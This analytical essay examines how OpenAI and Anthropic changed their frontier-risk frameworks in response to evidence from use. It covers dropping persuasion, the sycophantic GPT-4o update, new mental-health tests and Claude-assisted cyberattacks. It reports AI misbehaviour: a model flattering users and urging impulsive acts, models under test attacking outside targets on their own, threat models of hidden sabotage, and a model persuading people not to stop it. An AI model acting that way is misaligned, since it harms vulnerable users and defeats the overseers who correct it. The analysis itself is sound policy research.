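OpenAI's definition of severe harm hardly changed, so it can't fully explain the removal of persuasion. In 2023, the definition already covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". Version 2 replaced the second part with the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The new wording is more precise and perhaps somewhat stricter, but a model that could control nation-states would surely meet either definition.

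The bigger change was in the purpose of the categories. In 2023 they were tripwires, and persuasion belonged among them if it could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if a model talked an engineer into giving away a password. Under the newer criteria, the severe harm must also be immediate or irreversible. Public opinion usually shifts slowly, and people can change their minds again. OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but this one and severity seem the most likely.

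OpenAI's reasoning is fairly strong for a model at the old medium level. Cheaply produced op-eds and better phishing emails do harm, but they probably don't kill thousands of people. The reasoning is much weaker for the old critical level. Someone with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest could use it on the staff of a weapons laboratory or a central bank, and the harm might be both fast and permanent. OpenAI could have answered that it doubted such a model was possible, or that no test could detect one, but it made neither argument.

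OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, which would have been milder than removing it. It did this for nuclear weapons, which it could not properly measure, and for several kinds of autonomy that it did not yet understand well. It didn't explain why persuasion should get less attention than these.

Parts of the old category survived under other names. In 2023, OpenAI included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In version 2, deception by a model falls under "undermining safeguards", and successful social engineering is part of "long-range autonomy". Both are on the research list. OpenAI removed persuasion by people using a model, especially attempts to sway large numbers of voters.

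### Whether the evidence from use played a part

The best argument for a link between this evidence and the removal of persuasion starts with timing. Between May 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published a series of reports in which influence operations gained little from its models, and in April 2025 it dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published in February, says that the company was revising its framework after a year of "insights from real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research". It also describes teams that monitor use of OpenAI's products and pass on what they learn to the people working on safety, so the company had a way to get its findings on influence operations to them.

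In the February document, OpenAI still listed persuasion among its frontier risks but put its reports on influence operations in a separate section on "non-frontier risks". It may already have thought of real propaganda as an ordinary abuse problem, separate from the catastrophic persuasion in its framework. In April, OpenAI again credited general experience in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), this time citing "lessons from the field" alongside its own testing and outside experts.

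These phrases are too vague to conclude much from. "Real-world testing" is an odd way to describe catching propagandists, and "the field" could mean real-world use or the field of AI safety. Version 2 is more specific about the experience that helped OpenAI prioritise risks. Its examples are threat modelling, work on new tests, consultations with outsiders, published research and other companies' frameworks, and they don't include misuse investigations.

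In its note on removing persuasion, OpenAI does link to one of those investigations, the February 2025 report, to show that it will keep looking for influence operations. It doesn't argue that the operations had failed and that persuasion was therefore safe to remove, though that argument would have been easy to add and would have made the decision look better.

OpenAI's treatment of biology and cybersecurity is another reason to doubt that low reach drove the decision. In the same document, OpenAI said its most advanced models were not yet capable of posing severe risks in either area, even without safeguards. It kept both categories because it expected future models to be more dangerous. If the absence of serious harm so far had been enough to remove a category, OpenAI should have removed those two as well.

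The evidence from use was therefore consistent with the removal but played no stated part in it. Under the two-part test, OpenAI changed its list, but the link to usage evidence is only conceivable. Still, if investigators had found in 2024 that a propaganda campaign written by ChatGPT had swung a national election, OpenAI would have struggled to drop persuasion a few months later, whatever its criteria. The poor results of the real campaigns probably made the decision easier to make and to defend in public.

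### The argument over OpenAI's replacement

OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules, including limits on political campaigning, and through misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported that this meant monitoring use of its models after release for violations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were, including their effects on emotional well-being.

This approach has some merit because the same model can write an honest campaign leaflet or a thousand fake comments, and a test before release can't show who will ask for which. Investigators can examine the accounts, the posting patterns and the people behind them. They had also found real operations, whereas the persuasion tests had mostly produced medium scores that rarely changed what OpenAI did. In May 2026, OpenAI covered manipulation again in a legal compliance document, but still argued that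 monitoring after release may be the best response to influence operations.

Mowshowitz objected that a persuasive enough model might convince people not to stop it. He was worried about the model itself persuading people, including those who are supposed to control it, which is a different danger from the one in OpenAI's investigations. An investigator looking for troll farms is unlikely to catch a model doing this, and a ban on political campaigning does nothing to prevent it.

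Monitoring also works only where OpenAI can see how people use its models. The worked example from 2023 included tighter security because a disinformation group with a stolen model could run it on its own computers, out of OpenAI's sight. The same problem arises without theft when OpenAI releases a model's weights for anyone to download, as it did in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. It could test those models for persuasion before release, but it has no user accounts to investigate when people run them outside its services.

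So the replacement handles propaganda made with ChatGPT reasonably well, but is poorly suited to the high and critical levels of persuasion that OpenAI described in 2023. How much this matters depends on whether models were ever likely to reach those levels.

### How the decision has aged

In experiments, AI models have been more persuasive than people paid to persuade. OpenAI's medium level was defined as matching an ordinary person or a typical op-ed, so the best models have probably passed it. It is harder to judge whether any model has reached the high level, because nobody knows exactly how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is.

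Such experiments use recruited participants, so they aren't evidence from real-world use. They show that researchers can measure at least some persuasive ability, but not that it leads to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The evidence so far supports OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a proven route to catastrophe more strongly than it supports the decision to leave persuasion off the research list.

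## Mental health and emotional reliance: usage findings that changed OpenAI's tests

Mental health is the strongest case so far of usage evidence changing what a developer tests before a release. During 2025, OpenAI studied how people confide in ChatGPT, withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter them, and estimated how many users show signs of a crisis. It then added two tests to those it runs on new models, but did not change the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework.

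### The study of emotional use

On 21 March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of "affective use", their term for emotional engagement with a chatbot. One analysed ordinary use of ChatGPT and the other was an experiment.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automated classifiers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each uses a language model to answer a narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant calls the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers check for signs like loneliness and dependence, and the other twenty run only if a related broad one gives a positive result. The researchers used them to make about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

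The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The two groups gave 4,076 survey responses.

Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most people rarely or never set off a typical classifier. The top tenth set off the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use mostly held steady or fell over time but rose in a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

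OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that a platform-wide average may hide affective use. A developer could see a reassuring average and miss a few thousand people who were becoming very attached to its product.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups.

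In a month-long experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives may explain both the long sessions and the loneliness. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who talk to it for hours.

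Only the first study is usage evidence, because the second was an experiment. OpenAI had both studies when it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework 25 days later. OpenAI's note on removing persuasion linked to the March research as an example of work on models' "relational capabilities" that it would continue outside the framework.

That decision was reasonable given the studies' findings. The studies measured loneliness, dependence and social contact, but not psychosis or suicide. Their results suggested that a small group of users might be at risk, but showed no sign of harm on the scale the framework requires.

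### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

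OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

Evidence from use contributed to the problem and then made it harder to detect. A thumbs-up usually means that someone liked an answer, but a person in a manic episode may like an answer that praises their plan to quit their job and live in the desert.

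The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide, but its launch review had no test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but admitted that their work was not yet part of its release process. The March study had raised concerns, but it had not led to a test that could block an update in April.

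After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

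OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier. It promised to make this use a more meaningful part of its safety work. OpenAI explicitly linked real-world use to its safety priorities here, which it did not do when it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

### The October estimates and the new tests

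OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said in the system card that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. It later acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as an area to improve. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October it published estimates of how often such situations arise.

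The estimates below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The groups overlap because one person can show more than one of these signs.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
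| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages are tiny, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published around the time of the April withdrawal, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. With that many users, the table implies about 350,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 750,000 in each of the other two groups.

The real numbers could be quite different, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 700 of every million users are in a crisis, and a classifier catches 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, that adds about 1,000 people, so most of those it flags are not in a crisis. OpenAI warned of this problem and said its estimates might change considerably as its methods improved.

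The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any large population are psychotic, suicidal or very lonely, and some of them will use a popular chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to their number, researchers would need to compare its users with similar non-users, or follow people from before they started using it.

The cause of users' possible delusions matters less for designing tests, though. If several hundred thousand people a week express possible delusions to a chatbot, its developer has good reason to check how it responds. OpenAI said it used real-world conversations, along with tests and user research, to understand where and how these risks emerge.

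OpenAI already had baseline tests for suicide and self-harm. On 27 October it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard tests for future releases. It said its definition of unhealthy reliance built on its earlier work in this area, which presumably includes the March study.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, was the first system card to report results from the new tests. In each test, a language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's policies.

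The version of GPT-5 from 15 August scored 0.507 on emotional reliance, and the version from 3 October scored 0.976. On mental health, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI tested the August version retrospectively because neither test existed when that version launched.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so an August score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave bad answers in nearly three-quarters of ordinary conversations about mental health.

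The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a company that trains a model to fix particular failures will probably see its biggest gains on tests built around those failures. Outside clinicians judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. This is a substantial improvement, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

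### Whether lawsuits explain the change

The new tests may have been a response to lawsuits rather than to usage findings. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his death. The company announced the tests about two months later, when it had strong legal and commercial reasons to show that it was taking the problem seriously.

The order of events suggests the lawsuit wasn't the original cause. OpenAI had promised more work on personal advice in May, and it was already developing benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, almost three weeks before the parents sued. The suit may well have sped up the work or led OpenAI to publish more of it.

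Lawsuits can also supply evidence from real-world use. A family that sues may present months of conversations that the developer's classifiers never flagged, alerting the company to an incident it had missed. If OpenAI writes a test because of those conversations, it has responded to real-world use, even though the evidence came through a lawsuit.

The state lawsuits against OpenAI came after it changed its tests, so they don't explain the change. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

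Legal pressure is a more plausible explanation for some of OpenAI's later measures. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that the company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 while facing several lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict practical information about weapons for users under 18 and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI announced these plans 16 days after the eight states sued.

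### What the framework still leaves out

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have added mental health or emotional reliance to its Preparedness Framework. When it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. When OpenAI announced its separate governance framework in May 2026, mental health was not among the areas it named.

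In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to describing mental health as a preparedness matter. When he announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness, he said the company had seen a preview that year of how models might affect mental health. He also mentioned models' growing ability to find security flaws, which the framework does track, but he didn't propose a new category.

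*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the framework's planned rewrite to the breach and to Astra's cyber capabilities. Neither gives OpenAI a particular reason to add mental health to the new version, though it could still do so.

Other developers have set similar limits on what their frameworks cover. Anthropic deals with self-harm and the encouragement of delusions through safeguards outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind has not used its lower tier of tracked risks for such harms.

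### A baseline test compared with a framework category

A baseline test and a framework category can both affect a release, but they work differently. The table compares OpenAI's public statements about each.

| | Baseline safety test | Tracked category in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI measures | How the model behaves in difficult conversations | What the model can do, using a version that rarely refuses |
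| What can block a release | A judgment that the behaviour is unacceptable, with no published pass mark for the new tests | Reaching High without adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | OpenAI, which hasn't named the people responsible | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| What OpenAI publishes | Scores in a system card | For major releases, the scope and results of testing and the reasons for release; also the safeguards if the model is above High |
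| Effect during development | None stated | Safeguards required at Critical |

A baseline test leaves OpenAI more discretion. The October version of GPT-5 scored slightly worse than the August version on extremism (0.925 compared with 0.933) and gave false answers slightly more often on a test of factual questions. These differences may be partly noise, and releasing the model was probably right given its gains elsewhere. But an outsider can't tell how large a decline would have stopped the release.

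If OpenAI's next model scored 0.85 on the mental health test, the company could either delay the model or release it with the lower score printed in the system card. Neither choice would break a published rule. If the framework required extra safeguards for any model scoring below 0.9, OpenAI would have to put them in place before release and explain its decision, and an employee who thought the company had broken the rule could file a formal complaint.

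On the other hand, the current framework is badly suited to this kind of harm. OpenAI tests its tracked categories by trying to find the most a model can do for someone determined to misuse it. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions isn't showing an advanced ability, and the user usually isn't trying to misuse it. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, but OpenAI and its clinicians found that it handled these conversations better, so a threshold based on capability could restrict the safer model.

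Even if the framework had included emotional reliance as a category, OpenAI might still not have tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o under it. The framework covers new frontier models and any other release that might plausibly cross a capability threshold. A minor update usually qualifies only if its capabilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount, and this one changed the model's personality with no obvious jump in ability. A baseline test that runs on every update would have had a better chance of catching it.

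OpenAI could get some of the advantages of a category without changing the framework by publishing a minimum score for each baseline test, naming who may grant an exception, and explaining any exception in the system card. A firm minimum would have drawbacks. OpenAI expects its new tests to change, so scores from different versions may not be comparable, and a company that has to meet a minimum may be tempted to write easier tests.

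Work on mental health may still influence how OpenAI handles the risks in its framework. In a later post, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others, but the company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Someone planning an attack could also spread the signs across many messages that look harmless.

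## Anthropic's category changes and the evidence of cyber misuse

Anthropic has revised its list of risks more often than OpenAI has, but in its change log it doesn't attribute any revision to people's use of its released models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for misuse in cyberattacks, which is the hardest part of this record to explain. Anthropic has published extensive evidence that criminals and spies use Claude to break into computer systems, and it has changed its detection methods, access rules and data retention partly in response.

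### The changes since 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic matched capability levels to required safeguards and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI explains. The table shows Anthropic's later changes to its categories and thresholds, up to version 3.4.

| Version | Change | Reason in the change log |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication reduced from a threshold to a "checkpoint" | At the level first chosen, it wouldn't call for stronger safeguards |
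| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold added for AI research | Rapid advances could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold added for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than the existing enhanced safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological weapons dropped; sabotage by AI models added; AI research widened to other key fields | None for these changes; the log links to a separate explanation of the rewrite |
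| 3.1, April 2026 | Automated research threshold clarified | Further discussion of how to apply it |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons rewritten | To better track the threat model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research threshold rewritten | Discussion had raised an awkward case |

Autonomous replication means a model copying itself, acquiring resources and continuing to run without human help. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards automatically for any model that could do this. Under version 2.0, the ability only triggered more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It didn't cite any real case of a model replicating or failing to replicate.

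The threshold for AI research has been the hardest to define. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant overall progress.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years of gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Since July 2026, a model can also cross the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic can judge both conditions largely from its own research, so it has little need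 for evidence from the public's use of Claude.

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biological threshold, a bigger change than readers would infer from the one-line log entry. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz accepted replacing specialists as a reasonable main scenario but worried about Anthropic considering only that route to a weapon.

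The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy for the February 2026 rewrite is a collective action problem: if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful may set the pace. This explains why Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but not why it removed nuclear weapons from the list or added sabotage.

When Anthropic writes about learning from experience in its policy updates, it usually means experience of running the policy. In its October 2024 review of the first year, it reported, for example, that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, but a surprising discovery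 about misuse would not by itself have triggered that review.

### A threshold that depends on how people use a model

The sabotage category grew out of the threshold for AI research. Under the 2025 policy, if a model became capable enough at research, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised this in a pilot report published in October and judged the risk from Anthropic's deployed models to be very low but not negligible.

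By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a sabotage report on the model anyway. Two weeks later, it added a separate threshold for sabotage, which it has since renamed "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

An AI system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The reliance and access conditions explain why Anthropic heads its table "Capability or usage threshold". They depend on what an organisation lets the model do, so nobody can assess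 them by testing the model alone.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic illustrates this with two extremes. It considers this kind of harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output, but highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

Two AI companies might use the same model to write training code. Engineers at the first read every change before it takes effect, while at the second the model makes and approves changes overnight and staff read a summary in the morning. Perhaps only the second company has crossed the threshold, but the first could cross it without any change to the model if it relaxed its reviews during a busy month.

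Applying this threshold therefore requires evidence of usage, which the developer may not have. Anthropic said it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about its own use, even though it expected major governments and other AI developers to use Opus 4.6 heavily. A government ministry could rely on Claude for sensitive work for months before Anthropic found out.

Anthropic's published argument for the category is mainly a forecast. The company argues that models about as capable as its own researchers could plausibly cause great harm, and that working on the problem early would prepare it for related threats. Anthropic's heavy use of Claude may have made this scenario easier to imagine.

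### Cyber operations before and after the rewrite

In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic named cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might call for stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for them. It planned to consult experts, test its models, and consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. This intermediate status was similar to that of OpenAI's research categories.

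In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped this entry and did not replace it with a threshold. It did not explain the decision in the change log, which contains no mention of cyber operations. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it mentioned its monitoring of cyberattacks only as one example of its wider research, alongside work on jobs and on users' delusions. By then, Anthropic had disclosed two major cases of cyber misuse.

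### What Anthropic learned from misuse

Anthropic described the first case in its misuse report of August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand.

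In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it suspected was state-backed. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and make decisions as it went. Claude ran large parts of this operation, whereas in the August case it had helped a criminal do the work of a team.

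Individual cases can't show whether misuse is becoming more serious, so Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised each account's behaviour and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use, which gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

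Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and what harm the attack had caused or could cause. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply factors like these, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. They added the factors, so someone who builds working malware with Claude can still score high enough to attract attention even if investigators can't find a victim. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether its attacks will succeed.

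The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Most attackers used Claude for preparation, such as writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in scores. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so if investigators got better at documenting serious cases, the average score would rise even if attackers behaved as before. More capable models might also have raised the score without any change in the attackers, because the score includes the model's contribution.

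Changes in the types of requests provide some independent support for a real shift. Requests for help with work inside a compromised network became more common, while requests for help writing malware and phishing became less common. The evidence that cyber misuse became more serious is therefore fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The study also showed that investigators could easily overlook a dangerous user. The November espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because of the software it had built to connect those techniques. Across the sample, attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of their risk scores.

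In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fell into seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities

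Only biological misuse clearly matches one of the four thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reserves those thresholds for potential catastrophes, while its investigators deal with any serious abuse of its products, so the limited overlap is not in itself a flaw.

The cyber cases in the report included a Russian espionage operation aimed mainly at Ukraine and Europe, and several criminal groups that stole data for extortion. After breaking into one software provider, some of these criminals took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic found that the method from the November 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. But it chose its most notable cases for the report, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

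Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but the company offers Mythos only to invited users, and the public had Fable for only part of the period.

### Why this evidence didn't create a category

Anthropic does not explain in either the policy or the February 2026 Risk Report why it left out cyberattacks in particular. It argues more generally that focusing on a few risks leads to better safeguards than spreading its staff across many.

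The August 2026 Risk Report also had no separate chapter or rating for cyberattacks, according to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise lists three threat models in the report: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Even so, cyber incidents contributed to one of the report's main conclusions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited them when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The main incidents involved models under test, so they were not evidence from public use. They counted towards misalignment because the models had attacked outside targets on their own initiative, whereas a criminal's use of Claude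 would not count, however much damage it did.

Severity is the most likely reason Anthropic left cyber out. Mowshowitz takes the argument to be that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, which fits Anthropic's focus on existential threats and global destabilisation. Theft, espionage and extortion are much less severe. Finding ten times as many extortion cases would be strong evidence of a growing crime problem, but it would add little evidence about whether a cyberattack could destabilise the world.

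The evidence bears more directly on Anthropic's historical check, under which a threat can rise in priority if AI is likely to change the past pattern of attacks. Anthropic itself reports specific reasons to expect such a change. Individuals can now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier, it says, and attackers can modify their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. Anthropic could accept this evidence and still doubt that the worst attacks would be catastrophic, but it is harder to argue that past attacks are still a reliable guide to the worst future ones.

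Anthropic also gives extra weight to threats that provide little early warning, which may weigh against adding a cyber category. Its investigators saw extortion in August 2025, state espionage in November, and wider use of the same methods over the following months. After a year of visible warnings, a company may reasonably prefer improving detection to adding a category. Anthropic hasn't made this argument about cyber, though, and a good record of past attacks doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice preparations for a much worse one.

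Mowshowitz called it odd to exclude cyber from the core threat models, "even now". He understood the argument about severity but thought that, in practice, Anthropic needed to deal with the risk. He also worried that choosing a few example threats would lead the company to treat them as the only ones that matter.

This objection is strong where cyberattacks could contribute to another catastrophe. For example, thieves who steal a powerful model could run it without safeguards, and an attack on a laboratory could expose dangerous research. The existing thresholds cover parts of these scenarios, since Anthropic's recommendations for biological weapons include protecting models from theft. But an attacker doesn't need a biological weapon or a misaligned model to shut down hospitals or a power grid.

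The policy covers some catastrophic cyberattacks indirectly. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their products won't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This would include harm from a cyberattack. But the recommendation is industry-wide, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

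Anthropic has restricted a model over its cyber abilities even though cyber is not on its list of tracked risks. According to ai.rud.is, pre-release tests of Mythos 5 showed a major advance in offensive ability, and Anthropic held it back from general release. The public version, Fable 5, is the same model with broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic acted without a published cyber threshold, whereas OpenAI applied one before restricting its own work on Astra.

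A cyber category would mainly have improved the public record. Anthropic would have had to rate the remaining danger in each Risk Report, and outsiders could have followed that rating as new cases of misuse came in. Outsiders can now read detailed accounts of attacks and the results of capability tests, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to combine these into an overall judgment.

### Anthropic's proposal for legislation

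Anthropic does list cyberattacks when it recommends rules for the whole industry. Its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal published in June 2026, would require developers to assess four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic chose these risks because the potential harm is severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term.

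If a legislature adopted the proposal, developers would have to test their models for offensive cyber capability and publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to assess the cyber risk that remained after safeguards. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require this assessment. Anthropic revised the policy in May and July 2026, shortly before and after it published the proposal.

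The two positions use different definitions of catastrophe, so they are less contradictory than they look. For its proposal, Anthropic recommended a definition in line with California's law, which can count a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. An AI-enabled attack on that scale would far exceed California's damage threshold, but it would probably not destabilise global systems in the way the Responsible Scaling Policy describes.

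Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy on its Transparency Hub. The company introduced this separate document to meet California's requirements, and it covers cyber offence there. Anthropic therefore has formal procedures for assessing cyber risk, but they come from a document written to comply with a law, and they don't show that misuse evidence led the company to add a category.

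The proposal still means that Anthropic can't defend leaving cyber out of its voluntary policy by arguing that the risk is too vague to assess regularly, since it wants the law to make every large developer assess it. Anthropic can consistently argue that the voluntary policy should concentrate on even worse outcomes, but it would help if the company said so explicitly.

### What the evidence did change

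Misuse investigations have clearly changed how Anthropic detects attacks. After the extortion case of August 2025, Anthropic built a classifier, an automated screening tool, for that kind of activity. After the study of banned accounts, it updated its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk attackers. It also began developing ways to recognise attacks in which a model carries out many steps on its own, because the standard catalogue of techniques has no entries for that behaviour.

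Guru and colleagues also describe changes to access. Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited requests as they arrive, including requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. Other requests are harder to judge because attackers and defenders both make them. For example, a hospital's security team may test its own network with methods a criminal would use. Anthropic handles these requests through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets people doing defensive work keep using its models.

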